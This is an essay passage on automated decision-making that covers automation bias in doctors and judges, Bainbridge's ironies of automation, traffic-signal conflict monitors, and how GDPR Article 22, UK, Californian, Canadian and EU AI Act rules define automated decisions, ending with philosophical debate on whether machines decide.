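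Some workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy didn't suffer. A bonus of 75 pence for the top tenth had no clear effect. Workers who had been more sceptical about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate, because they missed fewer errors. Since nobody can assign attitudes at random, something else about the sceptics may explain this.

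Expertise helps, but doctors are also susceptible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
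|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done with none. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person first reaches the right answer and then abandons it for the machine's wrong one. In another experiment, reported in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice greatly improved the decisions of 223 health professionals, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

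Teaching doctors about AI doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and each worked through six invented cases. One group could see sound suggestions from ChatGPT, and the other could see suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had added. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, and the group with flawed ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

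Judges seem to behave differently. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who received a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, though they would presumably have reached many of the same decisions without it. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score. A separate analysis found that the score's recommendations would have been wrong more often than the judges were, so the judges may have been sensible not to follow them more closely.

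Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the more successful judges identified which of it mattered. Overrides can also be unfair. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reports that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a low-risk score if the defendant was Black.

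The difference between doctors and judges may come from how the experiments were designed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found none used experts on work like their own. The survey suggests that people in artificial tasks have little reason to check properly. This may partly explain the difference, but the mammogram readers were experts doing familiar work and still followed bad advice. Judges also have a hearing, a file and their own habits to go by, so the score is a smaller part of what they consider.

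People and algorithms can complement each other outside the laboratory too. *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised field trial in American child protection, found that an algorithm helped workers use new information about families. By law, these agencies must have other evidence before they investigate a report of maltreatment, so a worker can't act on the score alone.

### The ironies of automation

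Most of these experiments gave people plenty of errors to find, but a control-room operator may watch a machine for months before anything goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can make its operator's job harder. The designer removes the operator from routine work because people are unreliable, then leaves her the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when the automatic system fails.

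Those tasks require skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An expert who has only watched for a year may overshoot too. She also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, whereas someone who takes over in an emergency has to act at once, when the process is least likely to respond in the usual way.

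Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a heater slowly weakens, the controller can run it for longer and keep the temperature normal until the heater can no longer produce enough heat.

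Bainbridge also argued that monitoring a computer that makes fully specified decisions is an impossible task, however attentive the operator is. The computer works faster than a person and considers more factors, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

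"Impossible" may be too strong, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A dispatcher who can't calculate the shortest delivery route can still see that the computer's route leaves out a client. She can't tell whether a shorter route exists, so Bainbridge's objection stands in that respect.

Some of her remedies keep operators in practice, by letting them run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or by using simulators. The best automated plants may need to spend the most on training, since their operators get the least practice on the job. She also warned against creating extra failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. An employer that adds known errors to the material a reviewer checks runs some of the same risk, though less if the reviewer knows the errors are tests.

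According to a later argument in the same tradition, people keep checking a machine that often fails and relax when it seldom does. At some very high level of reliability, their inattention no longer matters much because there is almost nothing to catch. The danger is therefore greatest when a machine is reliable enough for people to relax but still fails often enough for their inattention to matter.

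A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. If a machine errs in 20% of cases and an alert person catches 80% of the errors, 4% of cases end in an error. If engineers reduce the machine's error rate to 5%, but the person relaxes and catches only 20% of the errors, the result is still 4%. The person has less work to do, but nobody is safer. The result is certain to improve only when the machine's error rate falls below 4%.

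On this view, a designer of a high-stakes system should generally wait to use a machine until it clearly outperforms a skilled person, or give it only the parts of the work it does that well and leave the person something absorbing to do. A visibly imperfect tool can also be acceptable if it adds information and keeps its user alert. The difficulty is deciding when a machine is reliable enough. An error rate of 0.1% still means 1,000 wrong decisions in a million. A machine with a low average error rate can also fail often in a group of unusual cases, and a person who has stopped paying attention will miss those failures too.

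### When overriding costs lives

Moor called it a "dubious maxim" that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. He imagined a country where human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year and computers drive far more safely, but accidents soar when people override them. In those circumstances, he argued, there is a persuasive moral case for not letting people override the computer.

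The arithmetic of review also applies to drivers who can override a computer-driven car. Suppose these cars would kill 1,000 people a year if nobody interfered, and that drivers who took over would prevent 200 of those deaths but cause 1,500 others by doing so at the wrong moment. The 200 lives saved would be a real benefit of the override, but allowing it would raise total deaths to 2,300 a year.

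In his example, Moor assumes that everyone knows the accident figures. That is plausible for cars, which make so many journeys that a record soon builds up, but not for a system that launches missiles on warning, because nobody can collect a record of its decisions in real attacks. The argument against an override therefore depends on evidence that is unavailable for some of the most dangerous systems.

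Removing the driver's override doesn't have to remove all human control. If a software update made thousands of cars misread the same road sign, the manufacturer or a regulator would need to be able to stop them. That power belongs with someone who can see the whole record, because a driver sees only the road in front of her. Moor held that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how a computer's competence has been shown and whether using it serves their goals.

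### Supervision by a second device

Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for anyone to stop. Bainbridge held that a plant needs a reliable automatic response to these failures, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also suggested that people who must notice rare events quickly may need "alarms on alarms".

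Many traffic signals already have a supervisor of this kind. A conflict monitor, separate from the controller but in the same roadside cabinet, measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps. A technician programs it with a list of the movements that can safely have a green light together. If two greens that are not listed together stay on for more than a fraction of a second, the monitor disconnects the controller's signals from the lamps and makes the lamps flash. Drivers must then treat the junction as an all-way stop, or as one where the side road gives way, until a technician has dealt with the fault.

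The monitor is effective partly because it checks the supply to the lamps rather than the controller's commands. If a damaged switch keeps a green lamp lit after the controller has sent the command to turn it off, the monitor will detect the conflict even if the controller is working correctly. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, had a lamp that showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position.

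The monitor also has enough time to act, because half a second is long for a circuit. It has the authority to take over the lamps, and boredom doesn't affect it. But its competence is very narrow. It can't detect when the controller gives a long green to an empty road, or when an ambulance needs to get through. The monitor itself meets the working definition, since it distinguishes safe from conflicting signals and acts on the difference with nobody present. Its list is also a specification, so if the technician wrongly marks two crossing movements as compatible, the monitor will let both have a green at once.

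The system must have a safe state to fall back on. A junction with flashing lights is slow, but drivers can usually manage it. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so a device that switched off a faulty autopilot would leave the pilots to take control in flight, perhaps with very little time. As with smoke alarms, false alarms can also far outnumber real ones. If a controller shows conflicting greens once in 20 years but its monitor trips needlessly once a month, there will be about 240 false alarms for each real conflict, and the maintenance crew may start to reset the monitor without looking for a fault. Somebody also has to test the monitor regularly, since a broken one looks the same as a working one until a conflict occurs.

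A second device can also direct a person's attention instead of taking over. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the suggestions. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each suggestion, based on the average of three AI models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

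The group received both the benchmark figure and the case-by-case ratings, so the trial can't show which helped. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and other models may spot those more easily than the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own. If several models learned the same mistake from similar training data, they could all rate it highly, and the physician would see a green light beside the wrong diagnosis.

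## How laws draw the line

Human supervision comes in degrees, but a law that gives people rights against automated decisions, such as a refused applicant's right to a human review, has to treat each decision as either covered or not. Most laws on automated decisions base this on whether a person took part and how seriously the result affects somebody, while laws on artificial intelligence base it on how the machine arrives at its output. The same system can therefore fall under one kind of law and not the other.

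### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The best-known provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. European regulators read it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes the right. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which usually include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

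*When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) sets out how regulators interpret these terms. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or status, such as a refusal of entry to a country. A similarly significant effect might be a lasting change in a person's circumstances, and the automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. This requirement is stricter than the test for action because the consequence must be serious as well as automatic. For example, a vending machine that rejects a coin acts on the customer, but Article 22 gives the customer no rights against it.

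Under the regulators' guidelines, a decision is "solely" automated if it lacks meaningful human intervention. For the intervention to be meaningful, the person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. Regulators and national courts also look at staff training, reporting lines and internal procedures. If a clerk signs every refusal without reading it, the decision is therefore still solely automated, as it is under the working definition.

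The GDPR has almost dropped the condition of discrimination, in the sense of telling situations apart. Its predecessor, a 1995 directive, covered only processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, such as creditworthiness or conduct (quoted in Jones, 2015, *The Ironies of Automation Law*). Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data and mentions the evaluation of people, which it calls profiling, only as one form. A website that declines a payment because of the card's country of issue hardly evaluates the customer, but the newer wording might still cover it.

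Article 22 also applies to favourable decisions. Norway's immigration directorate automates some approvals of residence and citizenship and sends the other applications to a caseworker. ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme, likewise issues an authorisation automatically if its checks find nothing, and officials handle the rest. Palmiotto argues that such approvals fall within Article 22 because, unlike the parallel EU law for police work, it does not specify "adverse" legal effects.

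In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the article in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would replace the prohibition with limited exceptions. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in particular to a looser test of when automation is "necessary" for a contract. If necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, a lender with no loan officers could justify automation by citing its own business model.

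Governments have resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, also keeps the prohibition but adds a recital under which an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank with a hundred loan officers might then rely on the contract exception, which would be much harder under a strict reading of "necessary". The prohibition could therefore cover far fewer decisions in practice.

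The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament had to wait until Parliament agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 therefore still applied in its original form in late October 2026.

### A score that somebody else acts on

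Article 22 is simplest to apply when one organisation both runs the computer and makes the decision. In the case that led to the EU Court of Justice's first judgment on the article, two companies shared the work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score estimating how likely a woman was to repay, and a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision.

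In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held, in case C-634/21, that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could claim to have decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

By the test for action, a score on a lender's screen only informs the lender. The SCHUFA judgment fits the test better if the lender's response is almost certain, because the score then settles the outcome. The score's effect depends on who receives it, as with a smoke detector's call to the fire service. SCHUFA's score can therefore be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does, even though it is calculated the same way for both.

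Palmiotto welcomes the judgment but thinks it will be harder to apply elsewhere, because the evidence in this case showed that the bank had hardly any discretion. If another bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores, that alone does not show the same lack of discretion, because its officers may independently see the same problems in the files. Comparing applicants with similar files on either side of the score at which the bank usually refuses would be more informative. If the refusal rate jumped from 10% to 95% at that score, the score would almost certainly be determining the result.

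### Britain, California and Canada

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act makes law a test that EU regulators had set out only in guidelines, though it doesn't define "meaningful".

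The Act changed the rules for automated decisions more than it changed the definition of one. British organisations may now generally make significant decisions by computer alone, provided they tell the people affected and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

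California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more precisely. Winters, Cavello and Richardson give the May 2025 wording of its rules in their history of such definitions for the Aspen Institute. The rules, which the regulator adopted that September, cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

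California's list reflects some of Wagner's signs of quasi-automation, including poor training and a lack of authority. Time isn't on the list, but it matters indirectly, because nobody can analyse a loan file in 12 seconds. The main duties apply from January 2027 to significant decisions in fields such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A California law of September 2026 applies the same idea to firing decisions made by AI alone.

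European law on platform work, such as deliveries booked through an app, goes further than Article 22 for the workers it covers. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) notes in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards* that it provides for human review of decisions that automated systems have taken or supported. Suppose a program recommends closing a courier's account and a manager agrees after careful thought. The courier would have no claim under Article 22, because the manager took part, but the law on platform work would still cover her.

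Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, also covers technology that only "assists" human judgement, so unlike Article 22 it applies even when a person takes part in the decision. Departments rate each system's impact on a four-level scale, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision.

### Definitions of an AI system

The EU's AI Act regulates artificial intelligence as a product, with requirements that depend on the risk. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt once in use, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

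The word "infers" largely determines which systems meet the Act's definition. A recital to the Act excludes systems that automatically carry out rules defined solely by people. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude basic data processing, such as an ordinary spreadsheet, and simple predictions, such as using a past average as a forecast. Systems that don't use machine learning, such as expert systems, can still qualify.

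This definition depends mainly on how a machine tells situations apart. The neural network that Xu and colleagues trained to recognise smoke would qualify, while an alarm with a fixed threshold would not, even if both sounded the same horn. A system can meet the definition even if it only makes recommendations and a person takes part in every case. A fixed formula that stops someone's housing benefit without anyone looking at the file is therefore subject to Article 22 but probably isn't AI. A trained model that suggests which claims a caseworker should examine is AI, but Article 22 doesn't apply if the caseworker considers each claim properly.

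The role of people also matters when the AI Act classifies systems as high-risk. The Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit, welfare and migration. A system on the list is not classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't "materially" influence the outcome of a decision. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. Palmiotto criticises the rule because it implies that a system with a minor role can't harm fundamental rights, and because the company that supplies the system makes the first assessment.

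However, the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if an official made the final choice. Under an amending regulation, the duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 at the earliest. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), dates that regulation to 29 June 2026.

### Six cases under five sets of rules

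The table applies these rules to the standard devices and to three systems that affect people more directly. The alarm only sounds a horn. The camera photographs cars that pass a red light, reads their number plates and sends out fines without anyone checking them. The lender refuses nearly everyone whose credit score is below a certain number. The ranked list goes to a manager, who chooses whom to interview.

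| Case | EU: GDPR, Article 22 | UK: Article 22A | California's rules | Canada's directive | EU AI Act: is it an AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Out: no "legal" or "similarly significant" effect | Out: no "significant decision" | Out: no decision about lending, work or the like | Out: no "administrative decision" | Out: a fixed rule, so it doesn't "infer" |
| Smoke alarm | Out: no personal data | Out: no personal data | Out: no "personal information" | Out: no "administrative decision" | Out with a fixed threshold; in with a trained network |
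| Traffic signal | Out: no personal data, despite the legal duty to stop | Out: no personal data | Out: no "personal information" | Out: no "administrative decision" | Out with fixed rules; in if it learned its timings |
| Camera that issues fines | In: a fine is a "legal effect" | In: no "meaningful human involvement" | Out: the rules bind businesses, not cities | In only if a federal department runs it: it "replaces" judgement | In if trained software reads the plates |
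| Credit score | In: the lender "draws strongly" on it | The refusal is in; the score itself is uncertain | In if it "replaces" a human decision, unless federal credit law covers the data | Out: the lender is not a federal department | In if learned from data; doubtful for a simple regression |
| Ranked list of job applicants | Out if the manager weighs each application; in if she just takes the top names | The same, under "meaningful" | Out only if she passes the whole test of human involvement | In if a department uses it for an administrative decision: it "assists" | In if learned from data; out if it sorts by a fixed rule |

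The thermostat meets the working definition better than anything else in the table, but none of the five sets of rules covers it. The first four exclude it because its output has no serious effect on anyone, and the AI Act excludes it because its rule is too simple.

The traffic signal is outside Article 22 because the loop in the road doesn't identify anyone, even though a red light arguably has a legal effect. A camera that reads number plates does collect personal data, and European regulators give speed-camera fines as an example of automated decision-making. If the police issue the fine for a criminal offence, the EU's separate law on police data applies, with a similar prohibition.

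The entries for the credit score show that the answer can depend on things outside the definition. British courts can take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it. California's privacy law exempts much of the data that American lenders use, because federal law already regulates it.

Regulators can also disagree with companies about ranked lists. Kalev and Vranjanin report that the data protection commissioner of Saxony, Germany, treated the automatic filtering and ranking of job applicants as automated decision-making even where the employer had set the criteria beforehand. Kalev and Vranjanin would consider how precise the criteria are and whether the tool has any room for judgement, though Article 22 contains no such requirement.

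### The visa-streaming tool

From 2015 to 2020, Britain's Home Office used a program that sorted visa applicants into three levels of risk, partly by nationality. Officials then examined the higher-risk applications more closely. Two campaign groups challenged the tool in court as unfairly discriminatory. The Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the court heard the case, and the full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

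Allocation can change the outcome even if an official makes every decision. Suppose 10% of applications from each of two countries contain a defect that justifies refusal. If officials look closely at applications from the country marked as risky and find 90% of the defects, but look briefly at those from the other country and find 40%, they will refuse 9% of applicants from the first country and 4% from the second. These numbers are invented, but a difference in scrutiny is enough to produce a gap in refusals. Palmiotto notes that applications from certain nationalities took longer and were more likely to fail.

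She uses the case to argue that "automated decision" is too coarse a category. In public administration, programs rarely replace officials completely, so a law limited to solely automated decisions does not cover most of what they do. Drawing on a survey of migration and asylum systems in Europe, she adds three categories for programs that leave the final decision to a person: automated triage, automated suspicion and automated evidence.

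Triage determines how a case moves through an office. After Brexit, Britain received more than 7 million applications from European residents who wanted to stay, and software helped assign them to caseworkers according to the difficulty of the case and the caseworker's experience. A mistake may only send a file to the wrong official, but putting a case in the wrong category can also do serious harm, as it can in a hospital.

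Another Home Office program sorts engaged couples into green and red groups to find sham marriages. A red result marks a couple for investigation, which can lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days. Officials formally choose each of these steps, so Article 22 doesn't apply, but the couple may experience the investigation itself as the main harm.

Automated evidence helps to prove a fact. Germany's asylum office uses software that estimates an applicant's dialect from a recording, with results such as 60% Levantine Arabic and 20% Gulf Arabic, and adds the report to their file. In Britain, the Home Office relied on voice recognition software to accuse tens of thousands of students of cheating in an English test. It cancelled visas, and some students were deported. Audits and expert opinions later showed that the system was full of errors.

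These categories are useful because each brings in older law with its own standards. Suspicion has to be reasonable, and people can inspect and challenge evidence against them. The EU Court of Justice has reasoned this way about programs that screen airline passengers for terrorism. Without asking whether the process was solely automated, the Court required reliable and non-discriminatory criteria, and an individual review by a person before the authorities act on a match. It also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria without human intervention.

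Palmiotto acknowledges that the boundaries between the categories are loose. Officials can put the result of a sham-marriage check in the file for a later residence application, where it serves as evidence. The visa-streaming tool looks like triage to officials, but much more like suspicion to an applicant whose nationality counted against her.

The test for action gives a similar answer without a new category, provided one names the consequence. The tool subjected some applicants to closer scrutiny, apparently without anyone considering whether the particular applicant warranted it, so it was an automatic decision-making system with respect to scrutiny. The Home Office's defence was true only of the visa itself, which the tool did not refuse. Palmiotto's categories add a guide to the rights that the applicant should have.

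### When rules about human presence misfire

Jones examines five cases in which a law put a person into a process or took one out, and argues that each intervention backfired. The oldest is an American law of 1893 that required railways to fit automatic couplers, because joining freight cars by hand was dangerous. In 1894, 1 in 428 railway employees died at work and 1 in 33 was injured. After the railways complied, the figures were 1 in 357 and 1 in 19, increases of about 20% and 74%. Casualties fell by 75% between 1920 and 1940, after companies adopted broader safety programmes.

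Jones concludes that Congress ignored how workers interacted with the equipment and with each other. The figures are weak evidence for this because they cover every kind of railway accident. Busier lines or more complete reporting could have raised them even if the couplers worked well.

Jones's case on searches is more persuasive. American courts have often held that the government doesn't search someone's information until a person sees it. According to Jones, this rule encouraged surveillance by machines on a huge scale. The National Security Agency's own definitions counted data acquired by a machine as "collected" only once processing had made it intelligible. This is the reverse of Article 22, which gives people more protection when no human takes part. An organisation can therefore avoid Article 22 by adding an employee and avoid the limits on searches by removing one, without changing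 what the machine does. Some scholars dispute that the case law requires a human observer, and Jones accepts that the question is unsettled.

Traffic-light cameras remove the police officer from enforcement. Jones reports that they reduce red-light running but cause more rear-end collisions by changing how drivers brake. Side-on collisions tend to be worse than rear-end ones, so whether a junction becomes more dangerous depends on how many side-on collisions the cameras prevent. When she wrote, many American states allowed cameras to operate without an officer, while Nevada allowed them only if an officer held them or they were in a police vehicle or building.

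The American rules on political telephone calls show the opposite approach. A campaign could call mobile phones without prior consent if a person dialled the number, but not if it used an automatic dialler. One judge justified the difference on the grounds that a human caller would realise that a number now belonged to someone else. Jones replies that the harm is an unwanted call, whether a person or a machine dials, and that the law should have enforced the recipient's choice.

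Her last case is the European right to have a person involved in a decision. She argues that this right has done little to reduce error or bias, and that it lets people who have always been treated favourably keep that advantage. She offers no measurements. Because exceptions weakened the 1995 rule, it is also hard to know whether human involvement failed or wasn't required often enough.

Jones concedes that five chosen cases may not represent a general trend. Still, the search and telephone cases show that an organisation can respond to a rule about human presence by rearranging its staff, leaving the people affected no better off. The danger is greatest where a reviewer's signature is enough, because reviewers often defer to machines. California's definition is less vulnerable because it specifies what the reviewer has to know and do, though someone still has to check that the reviewer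 does it.

### Would a broad definition catch a spreadsheet?

A law can avoid the problem by covering systems that help people decide as well as those that decide alone. Winters (2022) argues for this in *What's in a name?*, writing on behalf of EPIC, an American privacy organisation. His main argument is that a simple system can be just as harmful or inaccurate as a complex one. He cites the legal scholar Rashida Richardson's definition, which includes any tool that uses computation to "aid" or "augment" government decisions as well as to replace them. He suggests that a law can start from a broad definition like this and then single out particular technologies for stricter treatment, such as a ban.

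The usual objection to such definitions is that they would cover a spreadsheet. This objection has some force if the same duties apply to every covered system. Suppose a public agency has 500 spreadsheets that inform some decision, and the law requires a 20-hour assessment of each. The assessments would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six employees, and most of that time would be spent on spreadsheets about minor matters such as office supplies.

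Kalev and Vranjanin raise a similar objection to a literal reading of Article 22, under which an email service that refuses a wrong password could count as making an automated decision with legal effects. But the user can normally enter the right password a moment later, so the requirement of a significant effect already seems to exclude the ordinary case. Permanently locking someone out of her account would be different.

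Legislators have tried two ways to keep ordinary spreadsheets out of these laws. One is to name them as exceptions. A bill in Washington State excluded spreadsheets, calculators and junk mail filters, but only when they do not automate, aid or replace decisions about people's welfare or rights. California's rules exclude spreadsheets "provided that they do not replace human decisionmaking". Strictly speaking, these exceptions remove nothing, since a spreadsheet that plays no part in a decision was never within the definition. They mainly reassure companies, and their conditions prevent an employer from escaping the law by putting its formula for rejecting applicants in a spreadsheet.

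The other remedy is to define the system broadly and limit which decisions the law covers. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, an American bill, defines an automated decision system as any system that uses computation and whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". It places duties only on large companies, and only for "critical decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and healthcare. If 15 of the 500 spreadsheets in the example influenced such decisions, a similar limit would reduce the work to 300 hours. Congress did not pass the bill, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

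This seems the better remedy, because the 15 spreadsheets can do as much damage as more complex software. As Winters and colleagues note, the 2022 bill deliberately treats spreadsheets as consequential when people use them to make consequential decisions. The bill also avoids a weakness in the 2019 definition, which covered processes that make or facilitate decisions and left companies room to describe their processes as less automated than they were.

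The 2022 bill never defines "decision". Its definition of a critical decision refers to the effect on the consumer, but Winters and colleagues warn that a lawyer could argue that a decision is a psychological process. On that reading, an AI agent that cancelled someone's insurance might not have made a decision.

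## Whether such a device makes decisions

The argument that only a mind can decide predates the laws it might undermine. When Moor asked in 1979 which decisions computers should never make, he first answered the objection that they can't make any. He began by distinguishing two senses of "making a decision".

### Selecting and deliberating

In the narrow sense, making a decision is selecting a course of action. Someone who picks a card for a magician makes a decision, however thoughtlessly. In the broad sense, it also includes the work before the selection, such as finding out which actions are possible and weighing them. According to the objection, computers can make decisions only in the narrow sense. On this view, people can use a computer to make decisions as they might use a coin, but neither the computer nor the coin can investigate or evaluate anything.

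Moor's counterexample is a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel, an early AI researcher. Samuel estimated that exploring every line of play would involve about 10^40 choices and take 10^21 centuries, so the program looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a polynomial, a weighted sum of features of the board.

Suppose the formula gives 3 points for each piece the program is ahead and 1 for each central square it holds. A move that wins a piece scores 3, a move that takes two central squares scores 2, and the program chooses the first. Samuel's program also adjusts its weights as it plays, often against itself. If it raised the weight of a central square to 2 points, the second move would score 4 and the program would choose it instead. According to Moor, the program began as a poor player and eventually beat a human champion. He calls this a paradigm of decision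 making, and points out that a person could use the same formula to choose moves, but more slowly.

A thermostat makes decisions only in the narrow sense. It selects between running the furnace and leaving it off, but it doesn't look for other ways to warm the room or estimate what the furnace would do. It evaluates the room by comparing the temperature with the dial setting, but it doesn't evaluate the options. An engineer did that once, before the factory made the device.

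Whether a system decides in the broad sense can depend on its internal workings, even when its behaviour is the same. For example, one program that screens card payments for fraud might calculate the expected gain or loss from approving and from refusing each payment, then pick the better option. Another might look up a cut-off in a table that an engineer calculated beforehand, such as the 23% probability of fraud that Elkan's figures give for a $50 payment. Both would refuse the same $50 payments, but only the first weighs the options. Their behaviour would differ for an amount missing from the table, because the second program would have no cut-off to look up.

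The working definition requires a decision in roughly the narrow sense, and the selection must also depend on the situation. It therefore covers both card programs.

### Does a decision have to be conscious?

Moor replies to the demand for consciousness by pointing out that people make many decisions unconsciously. They often choose food or clothes without knowing why, and companies pay for research into the influences they don't notice. A driver in heavy traffic can make a series of complex decisions while thinking about something else, and may never notice having made them. If people can make decisions unconsciously, consciousness isn't essential to deciding.

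These examples all involve people who are conscious at other times, so a critic could fall back on the claim that only a being capable of consciousness can decide, even if some of its decisions are unconscious. That claim is harder to refute, but it needs its own argument. If awareness played no part in the driver's choice to brake, it is unclear why the capacity for awareness should determine whether braking was a decision. That capacity may still matter a great deal for whether anyone can blame the driver.

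Lloyd also separates deciding from consciousness. A phone's operating system determines which apps run and how much memory to give each app and itself. He regards the system as a "decider" par excellence, but says its limited ability to represent itself is far from full self-consciousness.

### The engineer's decision or the device's

Perhaps the people who design and set the machine make the decision, and the machine only carries it out. With a thermostat, the engineer decided how it should respond to a cold room, and the owner chose 20 °C.

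Moor thinks this objection confuses the power to make decisions with the ability to make them. Having the power means being in the right position and having the authority. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. People can likewise give a computer the power to decide, and using it this way doesn't show that it decides nothing.

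This reply works better for the checkers program than for the thermostat. The program can choose a move that its programmer would never have found, so it has an ability of its own. The thermostat has much less ability of its own, because its engineer chose the response to every reading in advance.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) treats a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour to a change in how its actions affect the world. Suppose an installer connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a furnace. The thermostat will switch on the cooling whenever the room is cold, so the device alone is not an agent. But if the designers had known about the connection, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, the training process in reinforcement learning, a method based on trial, error and reward,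 adapts to such changes, but the finished program generally doesn't.

That result partly supports the objection, because the adaptability lies with the designers. But when a room becomes cold at 2.40 one afternoon, the designers don't know it, and the owner may not either. If starting the furnace then is the designers' decision, they made it without knowing that there was a reason to start it.

Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, distinguishes original from derivative decisions, which partly supports each side. An original decision requires independent thought, while a derivative decision implements an earlier original one. A sport's governing body makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative ones during the match. Many decisions are mixed. For example, the writer of a competition essay chooses the argument but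 has to keep to the word limit. On this account, the owner made an original decision to keep the room at 20 °C, and the thermostat makes a derivative decision when it starts the furnace at 2.40.

### Is following a rule choosing?

A referee has to judge whether a tackle was a foul, but applying the thermostat's rule requires no judgment. Critics can therefore argue that the thermostat doesn't choose, even in a derivative way.

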